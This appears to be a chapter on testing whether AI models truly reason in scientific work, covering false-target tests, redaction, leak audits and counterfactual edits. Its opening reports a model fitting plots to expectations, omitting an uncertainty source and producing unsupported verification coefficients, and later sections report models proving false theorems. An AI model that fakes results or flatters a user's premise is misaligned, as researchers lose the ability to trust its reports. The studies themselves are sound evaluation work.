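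In *Vibe physics*, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how this happened in a real research project he began in December 2025. Using only text prompts, he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles that forms when electrons and positrons collide. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. After three days he had a 20-page draft with plots that looked as he expected. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been "adjusting parameters to make plots match" instead of looking for the errors.

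A later plot showed a smooth curve with an uncertainty band. Schwartz had asked for the band to combine three sources of uncertainty, but Claude left one out because its effect seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. When he asked Claude to verify its formulas, it wrote documents containing coefficients that did not appear in the paper. The paper's central formula was also wrong, because Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system.

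The corrected plot in the finished paper looks much like the faked one, so nobody could have told from the plot alone which calculation was sound. Schwartz knew only because he had checked the steps. He spent hours confirming that the central formula was the problem, then told Claude which part was wrong and to derive it from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula. The paper is good evidence that the model could do the calculation once an expert had located the error, but Schwartz says it could not locate this one itself.

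An expectation from training can have a similar effect even when the data in the prompt contradict it. Altman and Couch (2026) describe bluffbench, a test in which models interpret plots of secretly altered versions of well-known datasets. In one plot, larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never reported this and instead described the usual rise in price with size.

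### Supplying a wrong target

The direct test for a fitted derivation is to supply a wrong target and see whether the model still "derives" it. The experimenter asks for the same derivation with the correct target, with a wrong one, and with none. In the veltarin example, a model that works from the premises should reach 90 percent each time and object when the prompt gives 95 as the target. A model that fits its steps to the target will reach whichever of the two figures the prompt gives. The version without a target shows whether the model can do the calculation at all.

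The wrong target has to be believable, or the model may reject it without deriving anything. It is also best to avoid famous formulas, because a model that has memorized the correct one can reject the wrong one just by comparing the two.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) ran a large version of this test with false theorems. They started from more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model use the solutions to write false but plausible versions. An International Mathematical Olympiad medalist then edited these and discarded the ones that were meaningless or too easy to spot, leaving 504. One original problem asks for all functions on very large whole numbers that satisfy a certain equation. The false version asks for a proof that a function other than the zero function satisfies it, but no such function does.

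Petrov and colleagues used a language model to sort the replies into four groups. The best replies disproved the false statement and recovered the original theorem. Some noticed the error but did not recover the theorem, and others recovered it without disproving the false version. The rest offered a proof of the false statement, which the researchers call sycophancy. The model's labels agreed with human labels on 95 percent of a sample of 250 replies.

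All ten models offered proofs of many false theorems. The table gives the percentage for five of the models. The last two columns cover only the 321 problems that originally asked for a proof, split by whether the model had solved the true version.

| Model | All false theorems | True version solved | True version not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
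| o4-mini | 46.6 | 37.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1 | 55.6 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 70.9 |

Most models were more likely to "prove" a false theorem when they could not solve the true version, so part of the problem is that the mathematics was too hard for them. But when asked to prove false versions of theorems it had correctly proved, GPT-5 still produced an argument for about a fifth of them.

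These rates also limit how much evidence a finished derivation gives that a theorem is true. If a model offers a proof for every true theorem and for a share *f* of false ones, an offered proof multiplies the odds that the theorem is true by 1/*f*, which is about 3.4 for GPT-5 and 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The factor is lower if the model offers no proof for some true theorems. Checking the proof can give much stronger evidence, because a false theorem has no valid proof.

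The target can also come from what appears to be the model's own earlier reply. Petrov and colleagues asked models to invent a theorem, secretly replaced the reply with a false theorem from the benchmark, and then asked for a proof. Models gave false proofs up to 15.6 percentage points more often than in the ordinary test. A long research conversation may carry the same risk, because a wrong formula from an early step can become the target of a later one.

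Telling the models to check the statement first helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, by 34.1 points. Most of the gain across models came from replies that proved the intended theorem without pointing out the error. An experimenter who supplies a wrong target should therefore count these silent corrections separately, because the model has not fitted its derivation to the target but has not warned the user that the target is wrong either. Further training on good replies helped much less, lowering the rate for the small model Qwen3-4B only from 55.6 to 51.0 percent.

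All ten models are from 2025 or earlier. Models that solved more of the original problems generally gave fewer false proofs (correlation −0.62), so today's stronger models may well do better. That isn't certain, because DeepSeek-V3.1 solved the third-largest share of the original problems but had the highest rate of false proofs.

A researcher can also have a second system repeat the derivation without seeing the target. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) describes such a case with gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists worked out expressions for small numbers of gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number. Another version of GPT-5.2 independently derived the same formula and wrote a proof in about 12 hours. The formula also agreed with two known relations. The proof and this agreement support the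 formula whether or not the second system had seen it. But if anything in that system's input revealed the formula, its derivation doesn't show that it could find the formula for itself.

### What a report should disclose

Readers need the full text of every prompt, including follow-up messages, because a hint may come late in a conversation. They cannot check for leaks from a description such as "minimal background information". For another Co-Scientist study, on drugs for liver scarring, Gary Peltz of Stanford University told Dolan that his team had used a single prompt and published it with the system's response in a supplementary file. Peltz says the prompt named the area of biology to focus on and the laboratory method. Because the prompt was published, readers can see how far it narrowed the search.

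The report should also include every attached file and reference list and, if the system could search the web, a record of the pages it opened. In the cf-PICI test, a list of files would show whether the 2023 paper was among them, and the text of the introduction would show whether it hinted at the tails. If the people who wrote the prompts knew the answer, the report should disclose that and describe their feedback. Schwartz's stated rules were to send only text prompts, never edit files himself and never paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in those of other models.

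Leaving out failed attempts can make a rare success look typical. If a system finds the right hypothesis in 5 percent of runs, the chance of at least one success in 50 runs is about 92 percent. Schwartz complains that some automated research systems run hundreds or thousands of trials and present the best one. He reports that all the leading models failed when he first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, and that the finished paper took more than 110 drafts. If a system ranks its hypotheses, the report should give the whole list for every run so that readers can see how often the right hypothesis came first.

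Outsiders may be unable to repeat the work even with all of this. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's 2025 study was more of a showcase than a source of technical detail. She said it used so many resources that other scientists would have to work with Google to replicate it. Outsiders could still search published prompts and files for the answer without running the system.

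## Removing the results and checking that they are gone

The claims-only condition needs a version of the veltarin paper that doesn't reveal how the trial ended. An editor redacts the paper by removing the facts that reveal the outcome and keeping everything else. The editor should read the whole paper before changing anything, because a sentence in the introduction that looks harmless may reveal the result when combined with a later one. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measured how well language models remove confidential information from emails and student essays. One small model removed 64 percent of the sensitive statements when it had the whole text, but only 55 percent when it received the text in pieces.

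### Editing the paper part by part

1. Replace the title with a neutral one, such as "A trial of veltarin in chronic kidney disease".
2. Cut the results and conclusions from the abstract. If little remains, delete the abstract, since the introduction usually repeats the claims.
3. Delete the results section with its subheadings and tables. A table of the patients' age and kidney function at the start of the trial can move to the methods section.
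4. Delete figures that plot the outcome, along with their captions, which often state the finding in words.
5. Delete the discussion and conclusion. Check the end of the introduction as well, where authors often summarize what they found.
6. Remove citations of later work, such as a treatment guideline that recommends veltarin, and of any paper whose title reveals the result.
7. Rename the files, and replace the drug's name, the trial's registration number and the authors' names with neutral labels.

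The editor should use the same neutral labels in the version that keeps the results, so that only the results differ.

File names can contain the answer word for word. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined a test in which a model reads a bug report and has to find the source file responsible. 63 of 199 reports already included the name or path of a correct file.

Changing the labels does not always disguise a source. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) renamed the variables in well-known causal diagrams, then asked Claude Opus 4.5 how easily a model could identify each one. Claude gave one medical diagram 9 out of 10, partly because it had exactly 37 variables. These ratings are only the model's own estimates. A trial with an unusual number of patients may be just as recognizable, so the editor can round such numbers if the question does not depend on them.

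### Cues that survive the deletions

Authors tend to use the present tense for what they regard as established. A sentence such as "Veltarin protects the kidney" may therefore look like background in the introduction, although it reports the trial's result. Rewriting the text in the future tense, as if it were a plan for the trial, exposes such sentences because the editor has to decide what people knew before the trial. Similarly, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one language model turn news articles into forecasting questions and a second check that each question was forward-looking, for example that it used the future tense.

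The choice of follow-up experiments can also reveal the result. If the methods section describes a second trial of veltarin in patients with milder disease, the first trial probably succeeded, because developers seldom extend a failed drug to new patients. A long search for subgroups that benefited suggests that the first trial failed. The editor should keep only the experiments the researchers planned before they knew the result.

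Mathematical papers often define a symbol only for use in a theorem. If a paper introduces a constant just before its main theorem and never uses it elsewhere, a reader can guess that the constant appears in the result. After deleting the theorem, the editor can search for definitions that the remaining text never uses.

Editing a paper cannot hide that it exists. Journals publish successes more readily than failures, so a model that recognizes a published trial can use its publication as evidence for "yes". Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem, which they call logical leakage, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who gets this question in 2025 and knows that the answer is already settled can deduce that it is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

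Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar flaw, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers, simple programs that sort questions into "yes" and "no", were right on more than 80 percent of one such set of questions.

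The experimenter can correct for this by balancing successes and failures among the chosen papers and by drawing trials from a public registry, which lists trials before they have results and so includes many that were never published in a journal.

### Deleting text or writing a clean summary

Deleting the results keeps the rest of the paper's wording, but the gaps can hint at what was removed. For example, "Veltarin [removed] the loss of kidney function" nearly gives away the answer. Rewriting the text closes the gaps, but it can lose claims or add statements that aren't in the paper.

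Jeon and colleagues measured this trade-off. When 11 models redacted by deleting words, they removed 36 to 52 percent of the sensitive statements and kept 73 to 85 percent of the harmless ones. Rewriting removed up to 81 percent of the sensitive statements, but the model that removed the most kept only 38 percent of the harmless ones. In a check of another model's rewrites, about 3 percent of the statements had no support in the original.

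In a held-out control, accidentally removing claims matters as much as leaving results in. If the summary omits the sentence about the enzyme, a model that reasons from the claims will score lower in the claims-only condition, and the experimenter may conclude that it had been copying. The percentages for emails and essays may not carry over to scientific papers, but the same problem arises whenever one sentence contains both a claim and a result.

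The most careful way to rewrite is to write from scratch, as experts did for the *SciPredict* questions. Other experts then reviewed the questions in two rounds. The set took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000, according to Sehwag and colleagues. That is about 18 hours and $830 per question.

### People and models as redactors

For *FrontierScience Bench*, Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues (2025) tried to automate redaction but ended up doing it by hand. They collected 88 AI research papers from 2024 and withheld the methods as well as the results. Models had to propose the methods from the abstract, introduction and review of related work.

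GPT-4o sorted each paper into sections. Li and colleagues then dropped the methods section, but they still had to find remarks about the methods in the other sections. Each author edited a share of the papers, and one author then reviewed them all with software that highlights the differences between two texts.

Their three attempts to automate this step with GPT-4o all failed:

- A plain instruction with examples missed subtle mentions. In one sample paper, GPT-4o returned the text essentially unchanged.
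- Checking one sentence at a time caught more, but a single sentence often does not show whether it describes the paper's own method. Adding the neighboring sentences helped little and often led GPT-4o to delete background that the models needed.
- For the last attempt, GPT-4o divided the text into "thoughts", and a program deleted any thought that contained a stock phrase such as "we propose" or a name coined by the authors. The thoughts ranged from one sentence to whole paragraphs. In one paper, GPT-4o listed the general topic, "formative assessments", as a coined name, so the program deleted much of the background.

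Four models then proposed methods for the manually redacted papers. A panel of other models scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real methods, and the four models' average scores were all between 3 and 3.5. A score of 3 means the proposal has some similarities but misses key details. On ten proposals, the panel's scores differed from one human grader's by about 0.6 points on average.

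Li and colleagues warn that subtle hints may remain even after two rounds of editing. Such hints would raise the scores, so they would have been a serious alternative explanation if the models had averaged 9, but they cannot explain why the scores were low. Deleting too much could explain the low scores, and so could the scoring, because a sound method that differs from the original also scores low.

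GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may redact better. In Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues' *RedactionBench* (2026), the best models removed personal data slightly more accurately than people did, scoring 0.81 against 0.77 on 48 documents, where 1 is perfect. People agreed with the answer key on 89 percent of the items that should always be removed and 94 percent of the text that should stay, but on only 48 percent of the items that depend on context. Whether a sentence hints at a trial's result often depends on context too, so at least two people should judge doubtful sentences separately and report how often they agreed.

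### When the redactor has seen the result

A model that rewrites the full paper has the result in its prompt, and traces of it may end up in the summary. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. None of the stories contained the word. Holtzman and West then showed a guesser two stories written with different secret words and asked which one was written with a given word. The guesser was right up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

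Telling the models to avoid everything associated with the word did not solve the problem. Most of them then wrote text so unrelated to the word that the guesser did worse than chance. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 9 percent of the time, so reversing its choices would have made it right 91 percent of the time.

If the same model redacts the text and answers the questions, it may miss a hint while editing and still use it when answering. It may also add facts it remembers about the trial. Using a different model to redact avoids this overlap, but that model can still leak information. Claude Opus 4.6 matched words to DeepSeek V3.2's stories 87 percent of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did.

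Leakage also depends on the format of the text. Short jokes leaked nothing, and five-paragraph essays leaked clearly for only one of five models. A redactor that has seen the result should therefore fill in fixed fields, such as the dose and the number of patients, rather than write freely. A safer option is for a person to delete the results first and give the summarizing model only the remaining text.

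### Auditing the redacted text

The audit begins with a search for words and numbers that describe the outcome. For the veltarin paper, the search terms would include "slowed", "preserved", "approved", their synonyms, and the measured difference in kidney function in exact and rounded forms. An exact search misses some leaks, so its count is a minimum.

A second model then guesses the outcome from the redacted text alone. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models as traders in simulated markets, used a simple form of this check. The researchers gave models the instructions for an experiment and asked them for the main result. In at least some attempts, several models correctly answered that prices drift away from the asset's underlying value. They may have recalled the experiment or inferred the result from its design.

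The guesser's score needs a baseline, which is its score when it sees only the question. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) similarly compared a model's guesses about a personal attribute with and without the text. Suppose a guesser gets 58 of 100 veltarin-like trials right from the question alone. If it gets 59 right with the redacted papers, the audit has found no sign of a leak. A score of 80 suggests a leak, and so does a score of 30, because text that reliably leads the guesser to the wrong answer still contains information about the result.

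Duong and colleagues showed this with descriptions of medical cases. They replaced words that revealed a patient's sex with words for the opposite sex, which misled the guesser in 74 percent of cases. This swap was the most private of the edits they compared, according to a score that counted only correct information. When they told the guesser about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77.

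A guesser can beat the baseline without a leak, because the redacted paper still contains the claims and a strong model may reason from them. To tell reasoning from a leak, the experimenter can remove the claims as well and run the guesser again. If it still beats the baseline, the remaining text contains a leak or the guesser recalls the trial. The experimenter can also use a guesser too weak to do the science, like the classifiers that Paleka and colleagues used. If even this guesser does well, the text probably contains a shortcut.

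Using more than one guesser is also worthwhile. Duong and colleagues compared pairs of edited texts to see which leaked more, and switching between three families of models changed the verdict in 124 of 504 comparisons. Only five of these changes were reversals. In the rest, a clear difference appeared or disappeared. Jeon and colleagues warn that a guesser trained on the original text may recall the missing facts, which would then be mistaken for a leak. Using papers published after the guesser's training cutoff reduces this risk.

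Next, a person who did not do the editing grades each text as stating the outcome, hinting at it or giving no sign of it. The experimenter repairs or drops the texts that fail, and audits the repaired ones again. Chandak and colleagues found leaks in over 40 percent of the forecasting questions they had selected, even though they had told the model that wrote the questions to avoid leaks. A second model replaced the revealing details with generic placeholders, and a search then discarded any question that still contained the answer. This stage removed only about 4 percent of the questions.

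Dropping texts is simpler but changes the sample. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* paired each of the 199 fault reports with a similar one from outside the test, then dropped the 98 pairs in which either report named a correct file. The test's remaining reports were about half as long as the ones dropped, so the results applied mainly to short reports. Similarly, dropping every trial whose result is hard to hide may leave mostly trials with small or mixed effects.

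### Redacting 61 theorems

In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could work out a theorem from the material that leads up to it. They used 61 main theorems from 12 papers in commutative algebra, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and statistics. For each theorem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to write one conjecture, a mathematical statement without a proof. It could not see the theorem or search the web.

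The same model had done the redaction. It first listed everything relevant to a theorem, including the theorem itself and its proof strategy. It then rewrote this list with the instruction "keep setup, remove answers". For example, it could turn a statement that a quantity equals a certain formula into a remark that the setting includes such a quantity.

The redacted text had six components. Five summarized the source paper: the general setting, the definitions, the particular mathematical objects, the constraints on them, and supporting examples and constructions. The model added the sixth, called "generalization axes", which suggested directions for a conjecture, such as weakening an assumption.

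LaHue and colleagues ran 13 conditions: one with all six components, six that each left one out, and six that each kept only one. Running each condition on 61 theorems produced 793 conjectures. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored how well each conjecture matched the hidden theorem, from 0 to 1 (its alignment). With all six components, the average alignment was 0.607.

| Component | Alignment without it | Alignment with it alone |
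|---|---|---|
| General setting | 0.582 | 0.348 |
| Definitions and notation | 0.572 | 0.397 |
| Mathematical objects | 0.575 | 0.457 |
| Constraints | 0.520 | 0.348 |
| Examples and constructions | 0.579 | 0.270 |
| Generalization axes | 0.641 | 0.266 |

Removing the constraints caused the largest drop, 0.087, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.055). Gemma also scored the conjectures for general quality, and the average score never fell below 0.82. Even with little context, the model usually wrote a respectable conjecture, but it needed more context to find the particular theorem. LaHue and colleagues call the components "largely complementary", but the small losses from removing one component suggest that they are also partly redundant.

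LaHue and colleagues' audit found no redacted text that still stated its theorem or conclusion outright, but it flagged 58 of the 61 for possible inferential leakage. The most common concern, at 40 percent, was that a text retained the structure of a proof, algorithm or construction. Another 21 percent were about hints at the theorem's form, such as an equality or an equivalence. The team removed or reworded revealing passages and kept all 61 texts.

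A separate audit compared the generalization axes with the theorems. In 12 texts, turning an axis from a question into a statement would roughly reproduce the theorem. In another 24, the axes revealed the theorem's type or structure, and in the remaining 25 they revealed little.

The audits make it hard to treat 0.607 as a measure of reasoning from the setup. No condition left out all six components, so there is no baseline to subtract. The general setting alone scored 0.348, which suggests that guessing, recall or leaks account for a good part of the total. The audit flagged nearly every text, leaving only three unflagged ones for comparison. A guesser's scores before and after the repairs would show whether the repairs removed the hints.

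Leaks could also explain why removing one component changed so little, since the same hint may have remained in another. Even the choice of objects could be a leak, because the model had selected them for their relevance to the hidden theorem. This may partly explain why the objects were the most useful component on their own.

A name can also hint at a result. One theorem states that a new kind of "reduced Gröbner basis", a standard form for describing systems of polynomials, is unique, and the model conjectured exactly this. Mathematicians have long known that ordinary reduced Gröbner bases are unique, so a model that had learned the ordinary theorem could guess the new one from the name.

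The generalization axes contained the most direct leaks, but they do not seem to have raised the average much. They scored lowest on their own, and removing them raised alignment slightly. The model could still have copied a few theorems without raising the average much. If the 12 texts with theorem-shaped axes had scored 0.9 from the axes alone, the other 49 would have needed an average of only 0.11 to give the overall 0.266. Comparing the scores of those 12 texts with the scores of the 25 low-risk ones would show whether the model had copied.

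## Changing the claims and results instead of removing them

Redaction shortens the prompt and leaves gaps, and either can lower a model's score. An experimenter can instead replace a fact with a different or opposite one, which is called a counterfactual edit. This keeps the prompt's length and layout, and the answer should change if it depended on that fact. The meaning of a changed answer depends on whether the experimenter edited a result or a claim.

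### Flipping the result and flipping a claim

To flip the result of the veltarin paper, the experimenter changes "lost less kidney function" to "lost more" everywhere the paper reports it, and leaves the claims unchanged. If the model now answers "no", its answer depends on the result.

To flip a claim, the experimenter removes the results and changes "the enzyme drives the scarring" to "the enzyme prevents the scarring". Veltarin still blocks the enzyme, so under the new claim it should make the scarring worse. If the model's answer changes from "yes" to "no", its prediction depended on the claim.

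| How the model answers | Result flipped, claims kept | Claim flipped, results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a stated result, otherwise reasons from the claims | No | No |
| Copies a stated result, otherwise guesses "yes" | No | Yes |
| Recalls the real result, whatever the text says | Yes | Yes |
| Guesses "yes" every time | Yes | Yes |

The first two models give the same answer when the result is flipped, although only one of them can use the claims. Flipping the claims tells them apart, so that is the test of dependence on the claims. A model that reasoned from the mechanism and ignored the results section would even fail the result-flip test, because the unchanged claims would still lead it to predict success.

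The claim flip also helps show whether a model is reasoning from the claims or recognizing the trial from its unusual enzyme, which the four input conditions could not resolve. A model that reasons from the claims should change its answer, while one that recognizes the trial will probably still give the real result.

A single flip can mislead if the model merely reacts to one unfavorable sentence. Flipping two claims separately and together guards against this:

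| | Veltarin blocks the enzyme | Veltarin boosts the enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme drives the scarring | Yes | No |
| The enzyme prevents the scarring | No | Yes |

A model has to combine the claims in the two sentences to get all four versions right. If it uses only one of the sentences, or always gives the same answer, it gets two right.

The flipped versions have no true result, because nobody ran a trial of the altered drug. The score is therefore the share of answers that follow from the claims, and the evaluators should write down the expected answers before running the model. A sensible forecaster might say "no" to both the original and the flipped version, because many drugs with a good mechanism fail. Asking for a probability avoids this problem. If flipping the claim lowers the answer from 0.4 to 0.1, the claim mattered, even though both numbers mean "probably not".

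The flipped claim should also be believable. A model might treat a claim that the drug speeds up scarring as a typo and ignore it, because no company would knowingly test such a drug. Changing the dose so that it blocks 5 percent of the enzyme instead of 90 percent is more realistic, because trials do fail when the dose is too low.

*Counterfactual reasoning* (2022) reports an early test of this kind, using everyday knowledge. It gave five models, including GPT-3, contexts that changed a fact about the world, then compared the probability of an ending that fit the change ("carrots") with that of one that fit the real world ("fish"). All five models shifted toward the ending that fit the change, although one barely moved on the smaller dataset. The models that had most strongly favored the real fact beforehand also shifted more, so knowledge of the fact did not stop them from following the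 altered premise.

### 250 cancer trials with the results reversed

Windisch and colleagues ran the most direct test of flipped results in medicine, using 250 cancer trials published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial compared two groups of patients and had one primary endpoint. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer only "positive" if the trial met its endpoint or "negative" if it did not.

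The researchers gave each model every trial in five forms. The first three were the title with the abstract, the title alone, and the DOI alone. A DOI is a permanent code that identifies an article online and contains almost no information about its content. For the fourth form, the researchers reversed the result for the primary endpoint and changed as little else as possible. The fifth combined this edited text with the article's real DOI, to test whether the DOI would make the model more likely to give the real result. In the last two rows of the table, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reversed result.

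| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Title and abstract, result reversed | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same with the real DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Always answering "positive" would score 0.584 on the first three rows. The DOI scores look only slightly better, but this comparison understates the models' accuracy because they did not always favor "positive". Averaging each model's accuracy on successful trials with its accuracy on failed ones gives 63 to 66 percent, while any constant answer would get 50. The models may have remembered some results from the DOI. They may also have used patterns in the DOIs, which can reveal the journal and the year.

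The title scores are harder to explain, because titles that openly state the result account for very little of them. Reversing the trials' results meant editing the results and conclusions of all 250 abstracts, but only 13 titles. A model that got those 13 right and answered "positive" to the rest would score about 61 percent, whereas the models scored 79 to 88 percent.

Windisch and colleagues suggest two other reasons. A title names the disease, the type of treatment and sometimes the endpoint, and some combinations succeed more often than others. The models may also have recognized well-known trials, since even the newest was about two years old when the companies released these models. We can't tell from the study how much each contributed. Replacing the drug names in the titles with invented ones would help separate the two, because it would make a trial harder to recognize while keeping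 the disease and endpoint.

The near-perfect scores on the reversed results show that the models used the text. A model that relied on memory would have given the real results and scored close to zero. A model that relied on the title would have scored roughly 12 to 21 percent, because most titles still indicated the original result.

But copying the stated result would produce the same scores. When an edited abstract reports that the trial missed its endpoint, the model can answer "negative" without any idea of how the drug works. This is the right behavior for sorting published trials by result, and it is what the researchers set out to test. Their study does not show whether the models could predict a result from the background and methods sections, because every abstract they supplied also reported the result.

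GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the reversed abstracts than on the real ones, possibly because an edited sentence states the result more plainly than the original. The researchers warn that their edits may have left unnatural wording that a model could exploit. Adding the real DOI lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores by about one point each, or two or three trials out of 250, which is too few to show that the DOI interfered. The researchers propose pairing abstracts with the DOIs of other trials as a further check.

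Replacing a result can also reveal a dependence that hiding it misses. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics problems together with four attempted solutions. In one experiment all four were wrong, and each ended with its answer in a separate field. Masking those answers with a placeholder did not measurably change accuracy. Replacing them with other wrong values made the model about 7 percentage points more likely to give one of the new values. The original answers sometimes still appeared earlier in the working, which may partly explain why masking had so little effect.

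### Questions where copying gives the wrong answer

In most prompts, copying a nearby example gives the same answer as applying the stated rules. An experimenter can write questions for which the two methods give different answers, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did with invented languages in *From Copying to Composition*.

In one such language, "small" adds the ending *-il* to a word, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt defines these endings and gives examples for "small one", "small many" and "big one". The model must then form "big many" with the new word *wug*. Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*. Copying the endings from the closest example, *zud-or-um* for "big one zud", gives *wug-or-um*. Every prompt uses new words and endings, so a model cannot have learned the answer in training.

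The researchers tested 17 open models with at most 13 billion parameters on 320 prompts. They measured how each model divided its probability between the copied answer and the correct one. Six models gave at least 70 percent of that probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30 percent, and three fell in between. Size alone did not explain these differences. Pythia-12B gave the copied answer 80 percent, while the much smaller but newer Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9 percent.

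Deleting the closest example from the prompt changed Pythia-1.4B's preference from about 8 to 1 for the copied answer to about 3 to 1 for the correct answer. Deleting unrelated lines made almost no difference, so the preference for the copied answer came from that one example and not from the length of the prompt.

However, choosing the right answer is easier than producing it. Qwen3-1.7B ranked the correct word first among four options on 86 percent of prompts, but wrote it on only 43 percent when given no options. Most of its failed attempts stopped after one ending. In a separate experiment, training a small model to ignore the ending it would have copied did not teach it to write the correct word at all. If an experimenter removes the chance to copy, the model may have no other way to answer.

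The same design works for drug trials. Suppose the prompt includes the claim that a drug must block most of the enzyme to slow the scarring. It also includes a result for talorstat, another invented drug, which blocked 90 percent of the enzyme and succeeded. Veltarin is identical to talorstat except that it blocks only 5 percent. A model will answer "yes" if it copies the nearest example and "no" if it applies the claims. The set also needs questions on which the example and the claims agree, because otherwise a model could score well by always contradicting the example.

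### Invented laws of physics

Claims that contradict the model's training go one step further, because recall then leads to a wrong answer. False theorems do this for mathematical proofs. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, did it for physics with three imaginary worlds:

- In the first, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv instead of F = ma). A steady push gives a steady speed, and an object stops as soon as the push ends.
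- The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because that is its natural place. Models have met this theory many times in training, nearly always as an example of a mistake.
- In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1 percent of its value each second, including the swing of a spring, the heat of a cup and the radius of an orbit.

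Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did five runs in every world. In each run, the model read 10 to 12 everyday observations, worked out rules that explained them, restated the rules precisely and used them to predict what would happen in new situations. Each step took place in a new session that contained only the text from earlier steps. A run passed only if it passed every required step. Six of the 15 runs passed in the first world, six of 15 in the second and none in Decay World.

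The models followed the strange physics better than the pass rates suggest. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five runs but failed three of them because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organized. If only the physics had counted, 9 of the 15 runs would have passed. Most of the other failures came from Gemini, which reverted to F = ma in four of its five runs.

The numerical predictions in Decay World are more informative. Of 60 predictions, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The models usually went wrong by assuming that the decay applied to energy and then using ordinary physics to work out everything else. For example, the rule shrinks a spring's swing from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds. If the spring lost 1 percent of its energy each second instead, the swing would shrink only to about 6 cm, because energy is proportional to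 the square of the swing.

Asking only whether the swing would shrink would have missed all 23 errors. An experimenter who changes a law should therefore ask for a number that differs between the real law and the invented one. Under the real binding formula used earlier, a drug at concentration *c* = 9*K* blocks 90 percent of the enzyme. The experimenter could state in the prompt that, in this world, the blocked share is *c* / (*c* + 3*K*). The right answer is then 75 percent, and a model that falls back on the textbook formula will give 90 percent.

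Zhang's prompts never state the law, so the models have to discover it. Zhang distinguishes this from deducing what a stated law implies. A held-out control usually tests deduction, because its prompt supplies the claims. A model that fails in Decay World may have been unable to find the law, but might still apply it correctly if the prompt stated it.

Asking the models to check their own work helped little. In each world, when they reviewed runs that contained an error, they reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time. A model's statement that it used only the supplied law is therefore weak evidence that it did.

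### Placebo claims

Adding claims to a prompt also makes it longer and more technical, which can change the score regardless of the claims' content. Suppose a model answers 58 of 100 trials correctly without claims and 70 with them. To measure how much of this gain comes from the content, the experimenter replaces the claims with placebo claims of similar length and style that are irrelevant to the question. In the veltarin example, these might explain how an ingredient in sunscreen absorbs light. If the model scores 68 with the placebo claims, the content of the real claims accounts for only 2 of the 12 points gained.

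In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) tested a very small French-trained model on English questions. Putting a short French-English word list before each question seemed to raise scores by 5 to 9 points on three tests, but part of this gain came from a change in the language of the answer template. With the template fixed, the average score was 43.8 percent without a list, 46.1 with relevant word pairs, 46.4 with random word pairs, and 45.4 with a list that paired English words with themselves. The model gained about as much from the two control lists as from the real one, so the gain is not evidence that it used the translations. The differences are small and the model is tiny, but without the control lists the researchers could have attributed the gain to the vocabulary.

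Placebo text can also lower scores. In Farmanfarmaian's main experiment, Qwen3-4B solved 27.7 percent of the problems when it saw only the problem, and 15.5 percent when it also saw four solutions that were all wrong. Solutions to entirely different problems, matched for length, put it 16.4 points below a fresh attempt. The difference between the effects of wrong and unrelated solutions was within the range of chance, so the drop with wrong solutions is not enough to show that their errors misled the model.

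That placebo affected the replies because it gave the model answers to copy. Of 192 wrong replies, 104 repeated an answer from one of the unrelated solutions. A placebo should therefore contain nothing that could serve as an answer. In the veltarin test, a paragraph about another drug's successful trial would be a poor placebo, because the model might repeat "succeeded".

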